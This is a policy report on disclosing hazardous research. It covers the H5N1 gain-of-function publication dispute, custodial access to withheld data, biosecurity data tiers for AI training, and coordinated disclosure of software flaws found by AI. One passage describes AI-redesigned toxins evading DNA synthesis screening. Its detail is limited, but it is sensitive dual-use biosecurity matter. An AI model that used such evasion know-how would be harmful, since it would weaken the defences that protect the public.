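Fouchier and colleagues disagreed with the board's December advice but complied with it. They argued that withholding the details would not stop anyone capable of using them, because the team had used only published methods and other virologists could easily think of similar experiments. They added that nature was more dangerous than any bioterrorist, since viruses from animals had killed many millions of people without human help.

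Participants at the WHO meeting agreed that the methods were not new. But what virologists could do is little guide to what less skilled people could do. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that less skilled people would still have needed knowledge and skill that the papers did not supply, but that a full description could have let some of them repeat work they could not have designed. Nobody knew how many such people there were, or whether any wanted to start a pandemic.

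The evidence about the virus was also thin. The experiments used few ferrets, and Keim told the Senate committee that this made some of the data less than definitive. The majority and the dissenters had read the same paper but disagreed about whether the virus it described was both lethal and airborne.

The classified briefing may have settled the matter for some members. Keim said it gave many of them the impression that full publication would not add much to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. He also said the board had to take this largely on faith, because the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called it one of the most incomplete security briefings he had ever attended. Fauci said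 he trusted the intelligence officials. The decision in favour of publication rested partly on evidence that stayed secret, so nobody outside the government could judge who was right.

Fouchier's argument about skilled virologists did not address the risk of accidents. If publication encouraged more laboratories to repeat the experiments, one of them might accidentally release the virus. Inglesby reminded the senators that researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and China had accidentally infected themselves with SARS, another dangerous respiratory virus, about nine years earlier. He said that even a virus 100 times less lethal than natural H5N1 could put millions of lives at risk if it spread like seasonal flu.

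### How much the details would have helped defenders

Fouchier and colleagues expected health agencies to look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and respond more aggressively when they found them. Developers could also check whether their tests, vaccines and drugs worked against the kind of virus most likely to cause a pandemic.

Inglesby doubted that this would help surveillance soon. Agencies sequenced few bird flu viruses, and very few of those quickly enough to act on the results. Even if they spotted one of the changes, they would kill the infected flocks, as they already did in any outbreak. The six dissenters added that a virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory's changes could distract from more important ones. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular genetic changes.

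Fauci answered that research often pays off gradually, and that NIH would fund very little if it demanded immediate benefits. That is a good reason to do the research and eventually publish it, but a weaker reason to publish it at once. The WHO group had rejected redaction because of urgent public health needs. If most of the benefits were years away, governments had more time to build an access system than the group assumed. Diplomacy was a better reason to publish quickly, because the countries that supplied virus samples were unlikely to wait patiently while the US government decided whether to trust them.

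### Full publication or nothing

Osterholm made the sharpest criticism of the March meeting in a letter to NIH on 12 April, which was leaked to *Nature*. Maher reported its contents in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm objected that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He wrote that this had merely "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier already had a further result that could raise the same issues. He also accused NIH of filling the agenda with flu researchers who had an interest in publication, and of inviting nobody who did front-line surveillance.

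Accounts differ on what officials told the board. Michael Imperiale, another member, told GBH that officials had said it would not be possible to share the details with some people and not others. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later stated that officials had not yet identified a mechanism for selective sharing but were still exploring one. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that NIH likewise told Osterholm its work on secure sharing was continuing. Either way, redaction was not a real option at the time, because the journals would not redact without an access system and none existed.

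The lack of a middle option may have changed the result. The GBH reporter called it one big reason for the board's reversal. If four of the twelve members in the majority had preferred redaction and been able to choose it, full publication of Fouchier's paper would have lost its majority. But the members had also seen revised papers, new data and the briefing, and some would have changed their minds anyway. The board never said how much each of these influenced its decision.

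Osterholm's complaint about the witnesses was partly right. Keim conceded to the Senate committee that the main speakers were biased, since they wanted to publish their own work, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for that. Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite. NIH replied that it had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from him. His concern about the future was better supported. The board that voted to publish also warned that findings too dangerous to share widely would probably appear very soon, and urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly. In November the board reported that the government still didn't have one.

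### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier was still not free to publish after the American decision, because the Dutch government held that his paper contained technology subject to European export controls and that he needed a licence to send it to *Science*. Fouchier and his lawyers thought the paper was exempt as basic scientific research. He told GBH that the government wanted to act before he formally submitted the revised paper, because after that the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish it.

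The Netherlands could thus forbid Fouchier to send the paper, whereas American officials could only make requests of the editors. He applied for a licence under protest in April 2012, and the Dutch government granted it within days.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a government licence to submit his paper to a foreign journal. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that the government had been right to require the licence. In July 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding the question, because Fouchier had received his licence and the centre no longer had anything to gain from the case. American inventors face the same difficulty when they challenge a secrecy order after the government has lifted it. The appeals court's decision left other European scientists without a clear answer about whether they need a licence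 to submit dangerous results abroad.

### What American policy did next

The White House issued a new policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting. It covered seven kinds of federally funded experiments, such as making a germ more transmissible, on any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins. Agencies had to identify these projects early and agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risks, which could include when, where and how widely to publish. If the plan did not reduce the risks enough, an agency could ask the researchers to redact their papers, or it could classify the work or end the funding.

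This moved the decision closer to the start of the research, when scientists can still choose a safer experiment. NIH soon reviewed 381 projects at outside institutions and found that 10 needed such a plan, seven of them on flu. But the policy included no system for sharing redacted details, and according to a footnote, restricting publication might trigger export controls. An agency that asked for redaction would face the same problem as in 2011.

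In its November report, NSABB proposed four signs that a flu result should not circulate freely: the research made a virus more dangerous, the harm could come soon, vaccines and drugs were inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. On the third sign, the board wrote that it might be right to hold a result back until countermeasures were tested and widely available. Nobody had set such a condition for releasing the 2012 papers.

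Later policies focused on whether the government should fund the research at all. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for work that could create a potential pandemic germ. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the researchers would communicate the results responsibly.

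In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace these rules from 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind at least until they finished.

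## Access to withheld data through an outside custodian

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of AI-redesigned toxins and left the study's most sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that tries to prevent the misuse of biology. Scientists who need the material can apply for it. The journal's editors had wanted this kind of access for the bird flu papers in 2012 but never got it.

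### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make custom DNA check their customers' orders, because the DNA could encode a toxin or part of a virus. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software no longer recognised it.

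Microsoft researchers started with ricin, a well-known poison, and sent altered sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in the student newspaper The Tech. Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 altered versions through it, and it caught almost none. When the researchers took their paper to a workshop that October, a White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute it.

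The larger study that followed, called the Paraphrase Project, covered 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*) generated hundreds or thousands of altered versions of each protein. They used computer predictions to estimate which versions were most likely to work like the original, then compared how many of those the screening programs flagged before and after an update. Before the update, results varied by program, and some flagged barely any. Afterwards, the programs flagged almost all of them. The researchers did not make the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

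In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening programs had a first fix within two weeks. The authors told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the fix in about July 2024. They took longer, between a year and a half and two years, to work out what to publish and how.

### How the authors got the paper into *Science*

The authors asked government agencies, biosecurity groups and policy experts what to publish, and got contradictory advice. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could repeat the work and build better defences. Others thought the details would help an attacker.

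The authors left the sensitive details out of their first submission and explained why. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gives a milder account in the podcast, saying that the peer reviewers wanted some of the missing details.

The authors responded partly by publishing more. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the authors, said that for each item, they asked whether publishing it would add to what a malicious person could already do. As a result, the *Science* paper includes much that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. They gave the rest to IBBIS so that other scientists could still examine it. Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

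### What IBBIS holds and who can get it

Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. The lowest contains the altered protein sequences. The next adds the record of which sequences the screening programs caught, and the highest contains the code. Each tier would save an attacker more work than the one below it, though someone with enough skill could rebuild much of the material with public tools.

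Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, an essay by Horvitz, describes the procedure. Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they receive, including a promise not to disclose it.

The committee is supposed to look for reasons to refuse, and to approve the request if it finds none. An applicant with no recognisable institution can explain why. Anyone refused gets a list of the reasons and can dispute them with IBBIS itself. Neither account mentions an outside body that hears appeals.

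Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity. With an endowment, unlike annual grants, researchers can't threaten to stop paying a custodian who shows their data to a critic. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. IBBIS can also declassify the material once the risk subsides, but Horvitz gives no date for this and no test for deciding whether the risk has subsided. James Diggans, a co-author who works for a DNA company, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were already two years old. The data may become obsolete well before anyone decides to release them.

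IBBIS does not appear to have published how many people have applied for access, or how many it has approved or refused. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme gives scientists real access or hardly anyone uses it. IBBIS could publish a yearly count without revealing anything hazardous.

### Botulinum type H: when the discoverers keep the data

Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had no outside custodian when it left the gene sequence of botulinum toxin type H out of its 2013 papers. The team, which had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby, also kept the bacterium that made it. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

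The journal's editors wrote that government agencies had approved this plan. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected them on behalf of the US health department, writing that the government had not read the manuscripts or recommended withholding anything.

Federal officials wanted the bacterium so that they could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that, without a live sample, he would "simply declare defeat".

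Other laboratories had no more success. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Hannover, said that even part of the sequence would have helped hospitals detect the toxin in patients. He said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Johnson (2014) objected in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new without access to the materials.

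When the CDC finally tested the toxin, it found a hybrid of two known types, A and F. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice against it. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker military antitoxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014.

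The original alarm had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that existing antitoxins are 20 to more than 500 times less efficient at neutralising this toxin than at neutralising the standard types, depending on the product. But the condition for releasing the sequence was that an antitoxin existed, and the government probably had one all along but couldn't confirm it while the discoverers kept the bacterium.

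For more than two years, officials did not know whether their stockpile would work against a toxin that they feared as a weapon. Other scientists had to work out the sequence from scratch. One of the journal's reviewers had agreed that the sequence was too risky to release at once, but suggested holding the whole paper for a year or two and then publishing everything. That would have avoided publishing a paper that others could not check, but it would have kept doctors from learning about the toxin in the meantime and would not have given the CDC its sample any sooner.

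Arnon's team was also poorly placed to keep the sequence secret. Anyone could request it under California's public records law, and Arnon worried about hackers. The team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. As a private nonprofit, IBBIS generally doesn't have to answer such requests.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the government's biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, thought the journal had been right to leave out the sequence but that the researchers should have shared it confidentially. CIDRAP reports that he proposed either giving such data to a third party with no conflict of interest or attaching a clause that forces their eventual release. IBBIS is a third party, but one of its staff helped write the paper, so a critic who wants the data must apply to an organisation with a stake in the results. The IBBIS scheme also has no clause that forces release.

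### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose sorting new biological data into five levels by hazard before anyone trains an AI model on them. They start from evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. When the developers of two biology models left out certain viral data, the models did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses.

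| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users of a managed service that logs activity and limits downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users who have proved their identity |
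| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. British researchers already study medical records this way. The arrangement resembles the chemical-plant reading rooms, where visitors may take notes but not copies.

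Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as people with government grants. If Congress is slow, the National Institutes of Health or a similar agency could write a first version. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science*, also calls on research funders to impose restrictions.

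The researchers set the levels by assuming that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that this is uncertain, and some models already make useful predictions from sequences. If future models can learn enough from data in the less restricted levels, the boundaries will be in the wrong place.

Access controls could also hinder research during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, suggests that the rules might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to decide when an outbreak is significant, which is hardest in the first weeks, when scientists most need the data.

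### NTI's framework for AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, proposed controls on the finished AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between giving someone a copy of the whole model and letting them use it online while the developer keeps control.

| Risk level | Who may have a copy | Who may use it online |
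|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1, and a model trained on the genomes of dangerous germs and checked against new experiments might be at level 4. A work email address and a recognisable institution could be enough to get a copy of a level 2 tool. At level 3 the developer might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for signs of a scientific career, such as publications. At level 4 the developer would also check the project, for instance by reading the grant documents or contacting one of the applicant's colleagues.

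Developers could control access to their own tools, or a funder, journal or new independent organisation could host many tools together. No central authority would run the system. In February 2026, Yassif wrote for NTI that NTI would next define the risk levels more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

Both proposals depend on people who have reasons not to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post on the University of Virginia blog, objects that universities promote scientists for releasing their software openly and would give them little credit for restricting it. Journals have some influence, as *Science* showed, but only over people who want to publish in them. A workshop report from the National Academies quotes a participant as saying that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and post their work online.

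### Expertise and money

A custodian has to understand the science well enough to recognise an implausible project. It also needs lawyers, secure computers and people to check identities. One of Carter and Butchello's case studies is a small international organisation that holds data from a study of DNA screening. The description closely matches IBBIS. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to need legal advice on its agreements and export controls. It also wanted guidance on how strict the checks should be for each tier, because no standard existed.

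A large institution could afford this more easily. Staff at American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures. But foreign scientists might not want to depend on the US government for access. One interviewee also said some scientists might fear being identified because their research could make them targets for funding cuts.

Slow decisions can also defeat the purpose of sharing. BioData Catalyst, an American platform for medical research data, warns that approval to use controlled genetic data often takes two to six months. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use its AI tools on restricted sequences, allows up to 30 days for a decision. Someone repeating a published study can wait a month, but that is a long time for a company that has just learned of a vulnerability in its screening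 software.

### Researchers in poorer countries

The usual signs of a legitimate scientist favour people at rich, established universities. Someone at a new institute in a poorer country may have no grant, few publications and an employer the custodian has never heard of. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess each case. IBBIS allows some flexibility, as it is willing to consider applicants without an affiliation.

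Flexibility carries a risk, since an impostor can also claim to work for an obscure small institute. Online access reduces that risk. The custodian can approve people more readily if they never receive a copy of the data, because it can watch for unusual requests and cut them off. Users also don't need expensive computers of their own. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want public money to build secure research environments that small laboratories could afford to use, but their plan is for the United States.

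### Copies that leave the custodian

Once a custodian sends someone a file, it has only the recipient's signed promise not to share it. IBBIS's scheme relies on such promises, and Carter and Butchello similarly propose licences that would forbid any further sharing of tools at levels 3 and 4. A promise may deter a scientist who could lose their career by breaking it, but it doesn't protect the file if a laptop is stolen, and the custodian can't make leaked information secret again.

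Keeping the data on the custodian's computers is safer, but a model trained there can retain much of the data's content. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore stop scientists from taking away models trained on the most hazardous data. This restriction would also make it harder for other laboratories to check or use the results. For data that do leave, they suggest hidden marks that would let officials trace a leak to its source, though such marks are still hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

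## Software flaws kept secret until a deadline

IBBIS has set no date for releasing its data on redesigned toxins. People who find a security flaw in software usually report it privately to the software's maker and set a date when they will publish it, which gives the maker a fixed time for repairs. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

The usual deadline is 90 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI models find software flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would cut its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, because AI had made it more likely that someone else would find them too.

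### From private report to publication

Suppose the diary company now sells a lock that opens with a phone app, and a student discovers that the app can open other people's diaries. She reports the flaw to the company privately. An engineer repeats her steps to confirm it and judges how serious it is. The company writes a repair, called a patch, and releases it with an advisory, a short notice telling owners which versions are unsafe and what to install. After owners have had time to install the patch, the student publishes the details so that other lockmakers can check their own apps.

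Any of these steps can go wrong. The company may deny that the flaw exists, or its patch may not work. *SoK* cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. A patch also protects only the people who install it, so CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats getting it installed as a separate phase.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades. A finder who gets no answer from a company can ask CERT/CC for help. If it takes the case, it plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the company, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The company therefore can't prolong the secrecy by not replying.

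### Why the secrecy has a deadline

A company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to pay for a repair, because its customers don't know they are at risk. American defence agencies are in a similar position when they renew a secrecy order on a patent. If there is a deadline, the details become public when it passes, unless the finder agrees to wait longer.

A deadline also gives impatient finders a reason to wait. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that, without a responsible route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they must publish to force the company to act. If one of them does, the flaw becomes public even if everyone else who found it kept it secret, as in the unilateralist's curse.

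Someone other than the finder may also know about the flaw. Attackers don't report the flaws they use, and *SoK* cites research in which attacks through undisclosed flaws lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. But publishing a flaw before a patch exists reveals it to every other attacker. The right length for an embargo therefore depends mainly on how long the repair takes and how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime.

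### How long finders wait

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* covers flaws that the team finds in widely used software. Openwall, an open-source security project, runs a private mailing list for organisations that distribute versions of Linux, a free operating system. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws found by the company's AI models.

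| Holder | Deadline | When full details appear | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | At the deadline | Case by case, for example if a technical standard must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days after a patch, or at the deadline if there is none | 14 days if a patch is nearly ready |
| Linux distributors' list | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | At the end of the embargo, though code for an attack may follow up to 30 days later | None |
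| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after a patch | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days after a patch | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |

Project Zero gives companies 90 days to patch the flaws it reports. If a company meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch. That means day 77 for a flaw patched on day 47, and day 113 for one patched on day 83. If no patch is ready by day 90 and the company has no extension, Project Zero publishes that day. The 30-day delay rewards companies that finish on time and gives users a chance to install the patch.

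When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the deadline to seven days. CERT/CC also publishes sooner in such cases. Otherwise, it considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts a shorter one would help.

Anthropic will negotiate a longer timeline for flaws in critical infrastructure or internet standards. It also generally accepts the severity rating of the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software. A maintainer who rates a serious flaw as moderate could therefore gain 15 days.

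Since July 2025 Project Zero has also, as a trial, announced each report within about a week of making it. Willis (2025), who works there, explained that the announcement names the company, the product and the date when the deadline expires. The public learns that a flaw exists but not how it works. Outsiders can see whether a company is about to miss its deadline, which adds to the pressure on the company while giving attackers little help. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the trial was still running in November 2026.

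### Who may know before publication

Many organisations distribute their own versions of Linux, and a flaw in the shared code can affect all of them. If one organisation releases a patch first, attackers can study it and attack users of the other versions. The private list lets the distributors prepare patches together. Its 14-day limit covers only the last stage of the work. Someone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before using the list.

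Openwall's statistics for January to July 2025 cover 44 reports. Half were embargoed for about a week or less. The longest embargo lasted 20 days, so the limit can be exceeded.

Members of Openwall's list may share a report only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw. They may not hint at the flaw to anyone else or give customers an early patch, even an unexplained one. Anyone who causes a leak must tell the list and the person who reported the flaw at once, then investigate. To join, a distributor must have a public record of at least a year of fixing flaws promptly, and an existing member or a known participant in the public discussions must vouch for its representative. IBBIS checks who applicants are and what they plan to do, while Openwall also checks whether they have used such information well in the past.

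Organisations that exchange security reports often mark them with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how far a message may travel. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER may go to people in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need to know. TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
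- TLP:GREEN may circulate within the security community but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR, formerly TLP:WHITE, may go to anyone.

Openwall equates its rules with TLP:AMBER, but doesn't let members share reports with clients or with the rest of their own organisation. When the embargo ends, the information becomes TLP:WHITE. TLP colours indicate how the sender wants information shared, but nothing stops a recipient from forwarding the message. The colours also have no expiry date, so an embargo needs a separate release rule.

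### Reports to European authorities

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report to the authorities, in confidence, any flaw that attackers are already exploiting and any severe security incident. A company must send a first warning through a single EU platform within 24 hours of learning of the problem (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). It must send more information within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available.

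The warning goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but can delay this for security reasons, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

Most flaws under embargo fall outside this duty because nobody knows of any attacks that use them, which limits what the authorities hold. While the law was still a draft, security specialists warned that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and that governments might themselves use the flaws.

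### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about flaws in most modern processors that could expose passwords and other secrets. The flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre. Chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to coordinate repairs, so Google extended its 90-day deadline. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report.

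The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers write their code in public, so observers noticed them rushing through a large change with little explanation. In late December a public message from an AMD engineer gave another clue. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious flaw, and outside researchers began working out what it was. The companies published the next day.

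Large companies had known for months, but some smaller cloud providers and operating system projects had little or no warning. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team until the flaws became public. It later explained to Congress that it had known of no attacks using them. CERT/CC, which was also left out, first advised people to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its own updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

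The flaws had existed for many years before several research groups independently found one or both of them in 2017. They remained secret because all the known finders agreed not to disclose them.

Solar Designer (2023), Openwall's founder, acknowledged that a 14-day embargo might not be long enough to fix many processor flaws. Such flaws had rarely been reported to the Linux distributors' list, and never with more than 14 days left before publication, which he put down to luck.

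Public code changes can still reveal flaws that are under embargo. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a Linux flaw that was to stay secret until 12 May 2026. On 7 May, a developer who did not know about the embargo disclosed the flaw after noticing a problem in a public code change. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," the developer said, adding that no AI had been involved.

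### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2014 a researcher at Google and a team at a Finnish company discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other. The flaw had gone unnoticed for years. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw, and reached different answers.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, an American think tank, studied a private collection of exploits and checked whether the flaws behind them had become public. Others found about 5.7% of the flaws over a year, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. They found under 1% in the first 90 days. CyberScoop reports that the share reached 40% after 14 years.

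In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched software makers' records for flaws that two different parties had reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Their first version estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. But many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get*. The revised study covers more than 2,600 flaws and puts the overall rediscovery rate at 12.7%, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

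The studies' results still differ by a factor of about two, largely because they counted different things. The flaws in RAND's collection belonged to people who wanted to keep them secret and useful, so those flaws were probably harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports of flaws, which attracts many people to the same code.

RAND also counted a second discovery only if it became public, so it missed anyone else who was keeping the same flaw secret. Ablon later said that comparing several private collections would be ideal, and that the results apply only to similar collections. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, but people mostly stop reporting a flaw once a company patches it. Their 12.7% is therefore the share of flaws reported twice, which is not quite a yearly rate. Neither study shows how often the second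 finder was an attacker.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports of the same flaw arrived within a month of the first. This suggests that people often search the same code at the same time, perhaps because the code is new or because someone has just published a new way of searching.

### Rediscovery with AI

Both studies predate AI models that can find flaws on their own. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, as saying that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day over about two years, ending in early 2026. Most were correct. The list was also getting duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

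Other maintainers described the same change on a public mailing list. Greg KH (2026), who maintains part of the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups reported the same flaw within the few days needed to fix it. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, saw this happen during embargoes. Bagnall (2026), who develops the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people had reported perhaps a third of its valid security flaws more than once.

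Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports more rediscovery as AI models improve, but gives no figure. The maintainers' numbers are impressions from busy projects that many people examine. Someone scanning an obscure program may be the only one examining it.

Early experiments found that models did not reliably repeat one another's discoveries. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model known for finding software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, although the researchers had told each model which file to examine. But those models are now several generations old, and an attacker can try many times. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), scanning the same code four times instead of once uncovered about 12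 to 20 more known flaws per model, and spreading the scans across different models uncovered even more.

### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures are from Anthropic.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
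|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed by November. Echo, the software supply chain company that compiled the May figures, warned that the flaws reviewed by then were probably not a random sample, so the rest may include many more false alarms. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms checking them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that some totals fell in November because the company had stopped counting duplicates among its own findings.

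That left 4,458 reported flaws not known to be patched. The 2017 studies give a rough idea of how many of them someone else might find. If *r* is the chance of rediscovery in a year and *t* is the time in years, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw within that time is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

Ninety days is about 0.247 years. If *r* is 5.7%, *P* is about 1.4%, which is 64 of the 4,458 flaws. If *r* is 20%, the top of the range that Herr and colleagues later corrected, *P* is about 5.4%, which is 239 flaws.

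| Assumed rediscovery rate | Found by others within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 21 | 64 |
| 12.7% a year (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 49 | 147 |
| 20% a year (top of their first estimate) | 81 | 239 |

The calculation assumes that all the flaws are real, that they stay unpatched throughout, and that the old rates apply to flaws found by AI. It also assumes that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, which neither study supports. RAND found that less than 1% of flaws were rediscovered within 90 days, while the formula gives 1.4%. If the flaws Anthropic found followed the pattern in Chrome, others would find at least 6% of them, or nearly 300, in the first month. If others found a third within 90 days, which is one way to read Bagnall's estimate for Samba, the number would be almost 1,500.

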